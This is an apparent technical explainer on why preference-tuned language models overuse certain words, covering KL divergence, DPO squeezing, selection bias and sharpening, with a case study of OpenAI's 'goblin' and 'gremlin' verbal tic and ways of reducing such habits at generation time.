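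To find out which cause applies to a given word, a researcher can compute the word's share of its slots in the tuned model at T = 1 without truncation, then compare it with the word's share in the text the model generates. Suppose "explores" beats "examines" in 87% of generated texts and the software runs at T = 0.5. If the computed share is 72%, temperature accounts for the rest, because T = 0.5 doubles the log-odds from 0.96 to 1.92. If the computed share is already 87%, the settings added nothing. If it is 50%, temperature cannot explain the result, and the researcher can check truncation or the model's own earlier wording next. The researcher can also score the base model in the same slots to see how much of the 72% was there before tuning.

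When a model's word probabilities are unavailable but users can set the temperature, repeated sampling gives a rougher estimate. The tester has the model complete the same unfinished sentence a few hundred times at T = 1 with top-p at 1, and again at the usual settings. With 200 samples at each setting, the test can distinguish a word frequency of 72% from one of 87%, but not reliably 57% from 64%. It also needs many different sentences, because each one shows the preference in only one context.

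## Which parts of training concentrate probability

Decoding settings explain little of the narrowing in most tuned models, so training must have caused the rest. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in how much more probable they would make one verb than its near-synonyms and in which verb they would favour.

### Mode-seeking

In 2022, people comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, one of the company's base models, noticed that the tuned model gave nearly the same answer to a question every time, even at a temperature of 1. They called this *mode collapse*, a term from research on image generators, and blamed RLHF. They later learned that the model had probably never been through RLHF, although OpenAI had trained it on the same human feedback by a related method. The usual explanation of mode collapse still starts from the objective that RLHF optimises.

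That explanation depends on whether training uses forward or reverse KL divergence. Let p be a target distribution over words and q the model's distribution.

reverse KL = Σ q(w)·ln(q(w)/p(w))

forward KL = Σ p(w)·ln(p(w)/q(w))

Reverse KL averages over the model's distribution, and forward KL over the target's. Suppose the target gives "explores" a probability of 60% and "examines" 40%. The table shows both divergences as the model stops using "examines".

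| Model's share for "explores" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 99.99% | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| 100% | 0.51 | infinite |

Dropping a word adds little to reverse KL, which averages over the model's own output, where the missing word never appears. Overusing a word that is rare in the target adds more. If the target favours one of two words 99 to 1 and the model splits its choice evenly, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is only 0.64. An objective based on reverse KL is therefore *mode-seeking*, meaning that a model that cannot match the target exactly scores better by concentrating on the target's most likely outputs than by covering all of them. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise forward KL, with their training text as the target.

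Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse form, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Their target is the optimum π* from the earlier calculation, which is the reference distribution π₀ multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z. Rearranging that definition gives r = β·(ln π* − ln π₀ + ln Z). Putting this in place of the reward in the training objective cancels π₀ and leaves

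average reward − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the left side means minimising the reverse KL from π to π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity.

Minimizing reverse KL does not inevitably cause collapse. A model can produce any split between two words by adjusting the difference between their scores, and reverse KL reaches zero only when the model matches the target. If the target is 60 to 40, the best model uses the two words 60% and 40% of the time. One word takes over only if β is small, the model has limited capacity, or training uses too few samples.

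A small β concentrates the target distribution on the answers with the highest reward. The direction of the KL divergence then hardly matters, because a model trained with forward KL towards the same target would learn the same distribution. When β is zero, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The reward scores one answer at a time, so the model gets no penalty for writing the same best abstract every time.

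The direction of the KL divergence matters again when a network has limited capacity. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of passage and must use the same split between "explores" and "examines" in both. The target share for "explores" is 99% in one kind and 40% in the other. Forward KL leads to the average of the two shares, about 70%. Reverse KL leads to the average of the two log-odds, 4.60 and −0.41, which gives 89%, so the network strongly prefers "explores" even in passages where the target favors "examines". Korbak and colleagues accept that a real network may be unable to represent the target exactly, but large models distinguish much subtler contexts than these, so limited capacity is a weak explanation for the choice between two common verbs.

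The shortage of samples is a more plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning updates a model on answers it has just written, so a rare word is rarely rewarded. If the model uses "explores" 40% of the time and "delves into" 5%, and training draws eight answers to each request, 98% of requests produce at least one "explores" but only 34% produce a "delves into". Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They assume that only sampled correct answers earn a reward, and show that among equally correct answers, those likelier under the base model are at least as likely to gain probability. They call this *selection bias*. Unlike a small β, it favours the verb that was already more likely.

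### Preference collapse

The preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe depends on the reference model. For two answers, let p₀ be the probability that the reference model gives the first, and pᵣ the probability that the reward alone would give it at the chosen β. The optimal policy's log-odds for the first answer are the sum of the log-odds of p₀ and pᵣ. This is the same as multiplying each answer's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

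p = p₀·pᵣ / (p₀·pᵣ + (1 − p₀)·(1 − pᵣ))

The tuned model rarely gives an answer when either factor is close to zero. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and raters prefer it 70 to 30 over the alternative, the tuned model at β = 1 gives it only 2.3% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues checked how often the reference model is this lopsided by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability for one response relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since the probability of a response shrinks with every token. If a response is 20 tokens longer than the other and its extra tokens have an average probability of one half, it is about a million times less likely.

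Two abstracts that differ in one verb have almost the same length, so length doesn't create an extreme probability ratio between them. The reference model usually gives each verb a moderate share, and a reward that is equal for both leaves those shares unchanged. Preference collapse can keep a rare word rare even when raters prefer it, but a 57 to 43 lean in the reference model becomes 98 to 2 only if the reward favors the leading word.

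Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that depends only on the model's own probabilities. Training then maximises the average of r − ln π, which is the average reward plus the entropy of the model's answers. The optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r), so under the Bradley–Terry model the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching*.

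Applied without modification, the method failed on the smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The model's text had a perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The reward model had not learned to score the vast number of meaningless token sequences near zero, and nothing else in the method excluded them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest.

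The measure of success was the KL divergence between the tuned model's preference within a pair of responses and the reward model's. It fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The remaining divergence is large, and the test covered whole responses rather than words.

Matching the raters' split would also make a model overuse rare synonyms, because it would no longer use what the reference model learned about how common each word is. Raters barely care which of four verbs an abstract uses, so the model would use each about a quarter of the time. "Delves into", at 10% in the earlier example of a reference model, would rise to 25%. The training would remove a habit of always writing "explores" but introduce this new one.

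### Separating entropy from the rest of the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) blame the KL penalty for lost diversity in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, whereas Korbak and colleagues credit the same penalty with preserving it. Both are right about a part of it. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π‖π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

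H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, and this term rewards variety. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the tuned model writes text that has high probability under the reference model. A single β scales both terms, so lowering it to give the reward more weight also weakens the incentive for variety.

We estimated earlier that explaining Llama's vocabulary would take a β of 0.02 to 0.03. That is within the normal range, since published RLHF and DPO runs typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. The comparison is direct for DPO, whose implicit reward is in Bradley–Terry units by construction, but for RLHF it depends on the reward's scale.

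Slocum and colleagues argue that when a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, and the Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts a nearly even split, the optimum would still choose one word nearly all the time. Their formula, which raises each word's share of the raters' choices to the power 1/β, supports this only in part. A word preferred 52 to 48 would be chosen 99.97% of the time at β = 0.01 but only 69% at β = 0.1, and an exactly even preference stays even at any β.

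Their remedy gives entropy its own weight, here called η (eta). The log-odds of two words at the new optimum are

tuned log-odds = (β/η) × reference log-odds + (reward gap)/η

Setting η equal to β gives standard training. With β at 0.1 and η at 0.2, the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward measured becomes a 62% share, instead of 72%, where the reference model gives both words equal probability. The reference model's preferences also weaken, so a 90 to 10 split becomes 75 to 25. The effect is the same as raising a DPO model's temperature to η/β, except that it applies to whole texts and so preserves their ranking by probability.

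Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Across 100 stories, the version trained with DPO frequently reused the same name for the doctor, along with the same gender and family relationship. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled them with fragments that are not words. Training with η/β = 2 gave similar variety with far less damage to the text. Choosing the doctor's name resembles choosing between words that fit equally well. The starting model had already been tuned, so some of the repetition may predate the experiment.

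Slocum and colleagues got their best results with values of η between standard training and full proportionality, and they suggest why developers might want some concentration. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in that dataset, and much of the disagreement is probably noise. Amplifying the majority's choice filters out noise, but it does harm where people disagree because both options are fine, as with two synonyms.

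### Squeezing in DPO

The formula for the optimum describes where training should end, but DPO can move words on the way there that no comparison concerned. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β·[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Only the difference between the two answers counts. Training can lower this loss by making the rejected answer less likely, and the probability it removes has to go somewhere.

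When a gradient step pushes down one word in a slot, it raises each other word's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most. The table applies this to the reference model's shares from the earlier example of four verbs, with steps of size 1 that push down only "delves into".

| | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
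| explores | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| examines | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| investigates | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| delves into | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Explores" ends up with 98% of the probability, although no comparison favoured it over "examines". Most of the change comes after the third step, when "delves into" has almost no probability left to lose and further steps mainly widen the gaps between the remaining verbs. Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*.

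In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) blame those late pushes. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats and that of chosen responses by 11.90, while the model's most probable output gained 5.85. The margin between chosen and rejected responses still grew by 14.45 nats, so a developer who watched only the margin would have thought training was succeeding. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on rejected responses that were already improbable, chosen responses gained about 1.2 nats instead. This supports their explanation, although they measured whole responses, not individual words.

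The invented steps overstate the effect because the force of the DPO loss declines as the margin grows, at a rate that depends on β. The force halves once the margin has grown by 1.1 nats at β = 1, but only after 11 nats at β = 0.1. In the table, "delves into" falls by about 16 nats. After a change that large, a DPO run with β = 0.1 would still push with a third of its initial force. A small β therefore promotes squeezing and also enlarges the effect of a reward gap.

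Publications use "squeezing" in two senses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for the fall in the probability of chosen answers, which other researchers call likelihood displacement. *ECHO* uses it only for the movement of probability towards tokens that the base model already favoured. The second sense is the relevant one for a verbal tic.

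In a plot of tuned against base log-odds, squeezing would produce a slope above 1 for verbs that appear equally often in chosen and rejected answers. Raters who favored familiar wording could produce the same slope, so a steep slope alone does not show that raters favored it. Squeezing can also make it look as if training installed a preference that came from raters. If rejected answers often contain "explores" because the model that wrote them tended to use it, training lowers the probability of "explores", and most of the lost probability goes to "examines" even if no rater preferred "examines".

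### Chance

Reinforcement learning samples answers at random, so chance can lead it to favor one of two equally good words. Suppose that "explores" and "examines" earn the same positive reward. Whenever the model writes "explores", training raises that word's probability, which makes the model more likely to write it again. The average change is zero because the rewards are equal, but a particular run can still drift toward one word and stay there.

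Whether the model keeps using the less preferred word depends on the update rule. Suppose "explores" has reached 95% probability against "examines", and training multiplies its odds by 1.65 each time the model writes it. The chance of drawing "examines" then shrinks so fast that the model has an 88% probability of never writing it again. Under the plain policy gradient, the step gets smaller as the probability of "examines" falls. At 95%, the same learning rate would multiply the odds by only about 1.03, and the model is certain to write "examines" again eventually.

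*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) studies this problem for options of unequal value. It defines an algorithm's *committal rate* as the speed at which it commits to an option that it keeps drawing, and proves that an algorithm must commit slowly to inferior options to be sure of finding the best one. The plain policy gradient meets that condition, but two faster methods, the natural policy gradient and a normalised gradient, can lock onto an inferior option. The theorem concerns mistakes that reduce reward. Applying it to two equally good words is a mild extension, since the reward does even less to correct drift between options of equal value.

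Two features of actual training counteract the drift. A KL penalty pulls equally rewarded words back towards the reference model's odds. Developers also usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same request, so if all the answers earn the same, the rewards don't change any probabilities. Chance can still change the odds indirectly. Suppose the two abstracts that happen to contain "explores" also summarise the findings more accurately. The update raises the probability of every token in them, including "explores". Over thousands of requests such accidents cancel out for common words, but they may not for a word that appears only a few times.

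If chance determines a model's favourites, training the same model twice with different random seeds should sometimes produce different ones, which no other mechanism predicts. Separately trained models should also have unrelated habits, but researchers have found overlap. Nearly half of Ansari's tuned models shared a favourite number, and Llama's overused words included most of those already known as typical of language models. Shared training data or shared tastes among raters explain this overlap more easily than chance does.

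### A shift that all positions share

Squeezing and selection bias help words that were already more probable than the alternatives, but *ECHO*, a study from the University of Tokyo and two companies, describes a mechanism that can also raise a word that started out much less probable. At each position in a text, a language model computes lists of numbers called *hidden states*, and its output layer turns the last one into a score for every token. During preference training, these hidden states drifted by nearly the same amount at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. *ECHO* calls this shared drift the *common-mode offset*.

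A ranking loss barely responds to the offset because it compares chosen with rejected responses, and the offset moves both. In four runs that collapsed, the offset lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the average margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. The output layer turned the offset into a higher score for one token. Once that gain exceeded the gap between the token and the base model's top-scoring token, that token became the most likely. In the main experiment, on ranked lists of driving decisions, Llama-2-7B learned to rank the best response first 99.5% of the time but ended up repeating the meaningless token "textt".

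Collapse occurred in 14 of 17 families of base models trained in this way. Most of the dominant tokens were odd, but Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash", words that suit the driving data. Interventions showed that the offset caused the collapse. Adding it to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the base model made the same token take over, while random shifts of equal size did not. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the scores cut the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0%.

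The offset adds to log-odds, and between any two given tokens it adds the same amount at every position. Sharpening multiplies log-odds instead. A token 17 nats behind the favourite would be 34 nats behind after sharpening with an exponent of 2, but one nat ahead after an offset of 18 nats in its favour. In the plot of tuned against base log-odds, the offset appears as a shift with a slope of 1, as would a constant reward for the word, although the "well tokens" did not win through anyone liking them.

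A weaker version of the same drift could produce a verbal tic without ruining the text. A word that does not fit the context may be 10 or 20 nats below the most likely word, so a gain of 3 nats would have no visible effect. The gaps between near-synonyms are small, so the same gain could decide which one is chosen. *ECHO* reports that supervised fine-tuning alone, without any ranking, raised some tokens by up to 3.4 nats. With only one competing word, that gain would raise a verb's probability from 10% to 77%. It is an open question whether a verb such as "delves into" ever gains that much, since large gains tend to go to rare tokens with unusually large entries in the output layer.

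The full collapse also needs a particular kind of loss. Standard DPO at β = 0.1 formed no well, even with three times the usual training. Its loss sums scores over the whole response, so an advantage of only about 0.3 nats per token is enough to make the loss small. The loss behind most of the collapses averages over tokens and keeps increasing the advantage until it reaches about 42 nats per token. The offset still grew under standard DPO, but it stayed small and spread across the vocabulary instead of pointing at one token.

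### Whether reinforcement learning mainly sharpens

Several research groups argue that rewarding only verifiably correct answers in reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, but this is disputed. If the same were true of wording, this training would amplify a slight preference for "explores" even though the reward doesn't depend on the choice of verb.

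In their proof, Gai and colleagues identify two biases. Only selection bias, which depends on limited sampling, changes the balance between equally correct wordings. The other, *reinforcement bias*, raises the probability of each correct answer in proportion to what it had under the base model. Likelier answers gain more, but the proportions between correct answers do not change. Suppose 24% of a model's answers are correct and use "explores", 18% are correct and use "examines", and the rest are wrong. If training raises the correct share from 42% to 90%, the two groups rise to 51% and 39%. "Explores" gained more, but its share of the correct answers is still 57%.

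Gai and colleagues propose a remedy that acts on wording. They subtract γ·ln π₀ from the reward of each correct answer, where γ sets the strength of the correction. This raises the reference probabilities π₀ to the power 1 − γ/β. With γ at half of β, the exponent is 0.5, and a 90 to 10 split between two verbs becomes 75 to 25.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) separates sharpening from rewards, and its comparison of objectives applies to synonyms. With a task reward and no KL penalty, all correct answers are equally good, so the objective does not determine the verb, but sampling accidents or squeezing can. With an ordinary KL penalty, two equally correct wordings keep the odds they had in the reference model. Those odds grow only if the developer deliberately sharpens the reference model or rewards likelihood itself.

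Experiments by Mittal and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded only for likelihood would be more likely to cut its answers short than to overuse one verb in otherwise normal abstracts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 19.6% of the problems on a mathematics test after training to produce its own likeliest text, compared with 66.9% after training with a task reward. Shorter texts tend to have higher probability, and training drifted towards them. When the researchers fixed the length, the model trained for likelihood solved 60.0%.

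In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) calculate how strong the sharpening would be. If the reward is the model's own log-probability for the whole answer, α in the earlier formula is 1 and the exponent is 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 11, which turns a 57 to 43 choice into 96 to 4 if the two verbs lead to equally predictable continuations. But for a 200-token answer, such a reward weights likelihood more than 300 times as heavily as the human ratings in HelpSteer imply.

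Some of the evidence for sharpening comes from methods designed to sample from a sharpened distribution, which solve about as many problems as trained models do without using any reward. Talwar and colleagues found that these methods do not reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The methods work mainly by searching for texts to which the base model assigns high probability, and simple best-of-n selection reproduces most of their gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely, accuracy improved only for some models and tasks. Two models can also solve the same problems while differing widely in how often they write "explores", so equal accuracy is poor evidence that reinforcement learning raises word probabilities to a power.

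Scoring near-synonyms before and after this kind of training would test the claim. If the training only favours correct answers, a plot of the log-odds after training against the log-odds before should have a slope of 1 and no shift. A steeper slope would mean that the training had also sharpened word choice, most likely through selection bias.

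## A documented case at OpenAI: "goblin" and "gremlin"

Outsiders almost never see the reward used to train a commercial model, so they can only guess which part of training produced a given habit. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published an account of a verbal habit that its own staff had traced. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models had increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

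### From complaints to a personality setting

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It gives no rate per response, so both words could have been very rare before the launch.

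A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which placed a standing instruction, or system prompt, before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore mentioned goblins at 26.7 times the average rate (0.667/0.025), while all other responses did so at 0.34 times the average (0.333/0.975). The Nerdy rate was thus about 78 times the rate in other responses.

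Training did not cause all of that difference, because the prompt itself asks for playful language. OpenAI's breakdown by personality lets us roughly separate the two effects. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and mentions outside Nerdy rose by the same 64% as under Default, the ratio for GPT-5.2 was about 3. On those assumptions, most of the gap opened between the two models.

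OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across the personalities, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a model that had learned from its pretraining text that self-described nerds like goblins would also mention them mostly under a Nerdy prompt. OpenAI published no figures for a base model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether training amplified an existing preference or created a new one.

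### What the reward audit measured

OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the score favouring the creature words in 16 of them. If the words had no connection with the score and the datasets were independent, the chance of the score favouring them in at least 16 of 21 would be only 1.3%. It is therefore credible that the score tended to favour these words.

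The size of the reward's preference for the words is unknown. Either a tiny or a large reward gap could have favoured them in three out of four datasets. OpenAI did not publish the gap, β or any token probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much the reward should have changed the words' probabilities. OpenAI described the rewards as "particularly high", which suggests that the gap was not slight. The case is good evidence that an unintended preference can grow into a habit, but much weaker evidence that a slight one can.

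The audit also compared whole outputs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the creature would show whether the word itself raised the score. Even if it didn't, rewarding good jokes would have made "goblin" more common if the word tended to appear alongside them.

The source of the scores is unclear too. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal. If people did not supply the scores, the preference came from how the developer specified the reward rather than from a shared taste like the one Juzek and Ward looked for in their raters.

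### How a gain compounds over training rounds

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. As evidence for this last step, OpenAI cites a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data that found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

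The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a loop can compound. Each round of preference training starts from the model the previous round produced and multiplies a word's odds by 1.5, roughly the effect of a 51 to 49 preference at β = 0.1. The middle column follows a word that starts out as likely as its only rival, and the last column follows a word that starts out in one response per thousand.

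| Rounds | Share against one rival | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.34% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 98% | 5.5% |

Each round adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.01. The earlier estimate that Llama's overused words would need a β of 0.02 to 0.03 therefore applies only to a single round, since four rounds at β = 0.1 would do as much as one at 0.025. The gains add up only if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. If every round penalized divergence from the original model, repeated training would reach the same optimum, and the word's odds would stay at 1.5 times their starting value.

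Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own unselected outputs passes a habit on to the next model without making it more frequent. If 0.5% of those outputs mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them about 0.5% of the time. The habit grows because of the reward, or because high-scoring outputs are chosen as the training examples.

Text from other sources also dilutes the habit. Suppose the previous model writes half of each round's examples and people write the other half, and preference training then multiplies the word's odds by 1.5. A rare word's frequency stops growing at three times its frequency in the human examples. If the previous model writes four-fifths of the examples, the frequency keeps growing by a little more than 20% per round. Whether a slight preference becomes a strong habit can therefore depend on how much of the training data the model wrote.

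The fortyfold rise under Nerdy would take about nine rounds at a factor of 1.5 per round. A single round at β = 0.1 could also produce it if the reward gap were 0.37, which corresponds to preferring the answers with goblins 59% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many rounds separated GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether the rise came mostly from compounding or from one strong reward.

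### The spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also appeared without it. The formula for the optimum does not predict this, because it treats each request separately. Sharpening does not explain the spread either, since it would have made a word as rare as "goblin" even rarer.

A more likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for every request, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means training added the same amount to its log-odds in both settings. The shared offset in *ECHO* adds to log-odds in the same way, although OpenAI reports nothing about the model's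 hidden states.

In public use, mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by a factor of about 40 under Nerdy and only 1.6 under Default, or 3.7 and 0.5 in log-odds. These figures differ from OpenAI's training measurements, and OpenAI does not reconcile the two. The training measurements compare stages of training, while the public figures compare two finished models. Later training on requests without the Nerdy prompt may also have undone part of the habit's spread beyond that prompt.

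OpenAI says a tic can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. If they use an answer written under the Nerdy prompt as an example without that prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers. OpenAI does not say whether its fine-tuning examples kept their original prompts.

### Metaphors instead of synonyms

The phrases that users reported to Mother Jones include "sensible little goblin", "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The slight-preference explanation relies on a choice between near-synonyms, but "goblin" did not replace a near-synonym in any of these phrases. Without the habit, the model would have called the oven dirty, chosen another image or left the remark out.

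There is a narrower slot after "little", where "goblin" competes with "gremlin" and "troll". But OpenAI found that the models overused trolls, ogres, raccoons and pigeons as well, so the training seems to have favoured a type of metaphor and not one noun. A model with this habit creates too many openings for creatures, whatever it then puts in them. (Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate, which OpenAI could establish only by examining the uses and not just the counts.)

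A small outside test shows how easily a few questions can miss such a habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers per model to each question. When the models were asked, without a system prompt, for a creature beginning with G, only GPT-5.2 answered "goblin", five times out of ten. When they were asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times. GPT-5.5 did not mention a goblin in answer to either question, or to a third about fantasy and adventure.

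The author took this as evidence against a training artefact, since a habit learned in training should have shown up. But a test has to elicit the kind of text in which the habit occurs, and the first two questions asked for single words, whereas the habit appeared in metaphors in longer answers. Ten answers without a goblin are also compatible with goblins appearing in up to about 26% of answers. GPT-5.2 seemed to have the strongest preference for goblins in the test, although OpenAI's counts from public use were higher for the models that followed it.

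### What OpenAI changed, and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions under GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped after the retirement. Based on the published shares, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, even without retraining, if former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned only as often as everyone else.

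GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The increase is OpenAI's best evidence that the habit could persist without the setting that produced it, but it doesn't show how the habit reached GPT-5.5. The fine-tuning data contained creature words, and the reward for the Nerdy personality may still have been active during part of the training.

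Employees noticed the habit at once when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's built-in prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

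The only later news concerns GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. According to 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5.6 had fixed the problem and would mention goblins only in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. The report gives no counts. Independent figures are unlikely soon, because Wu and colleagues, whose review covers releases up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. Even if measurements showed a decline, they would not show which change worked, because OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data together. To separate the two effects, the company would have to train one model with only the reward changed and another with only the data filtered.

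## Reducing the habit and checking the result

The remedy depends on what the paired measurement showed. If the decoding settings cause the habit, raising the temperature to 1 or switching off truncation is enough. If the model's own probabilities are concentrated, users can work around this with sampling rules and prompts, but only someone who can retrain the model can change the probabilities.

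### At generation time

The table uses the same four verbs as before in "This paper ___ the causes of X". In the amplified case, tuning raised each of the reference model's shares to the power of 4. In the installed case, it multiplied the odds of "delves into" by 20. The other rows show each case with a temperature of 4 or with the leading verb completely banned.

| | explores | examines | investigates | delves into |
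|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Amplified habit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| with temperature 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| with "explores" banned | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Installed habit | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| with temperature 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| with "delves into" banned | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0 |

The high temperature repairs the amplified case exactly, because it divides the log-odds by the same factor of 4 that training had multiplied them by. It fails in the installed case, where "delves into" is still the most likely choice at 35%, because changing the temperature doesn't change which word is most likely.

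Even in the amplified case, raising the temperature does too much damage, because it affects every word of the text. At a temperature of 4, the 50,000 unsuitable tokens in the earlier example would together be 500 times as likely as the favourite word. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a way to raise the temperature only for planning. The model first samples a plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the text from that plan at the default temperature. This varies what the texts are about, but the model still samples the verbs in the finished text from the ordinary distribution.

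A ban works better in the installed case, because it leaves the other three verbs in their original proportions. Subtracting 3 from the log-odds of "delves into" instead would restore all four shares. In the amplified case, a ban creates a new habit, because "examines" then fills 96% of the slots, a larger share than "explores" ever had. A milder penalty of 0.9 returns "explores" to its original 40%, but leaves "examines" at 58% and the two rare verbs at only 2% combined.

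A constant penalty also doesn't account for differences between slots. In the earlier five-slot example, a penalty of 1.6 returns "explores" to its base log-odds of 1.5 in the last slot. In the first slot, it lowers the log-odds from −2.1 to −3.7, further from the base model's −1.0.

Software usually bans a word by blocking its first token. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", the ban also removes every other word that starts with the token "cat". In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 score Gemma 3 12B's writing out of 100. Banning the first tokens of 8,000 overused words and phrases cut the score from 68 to 28.

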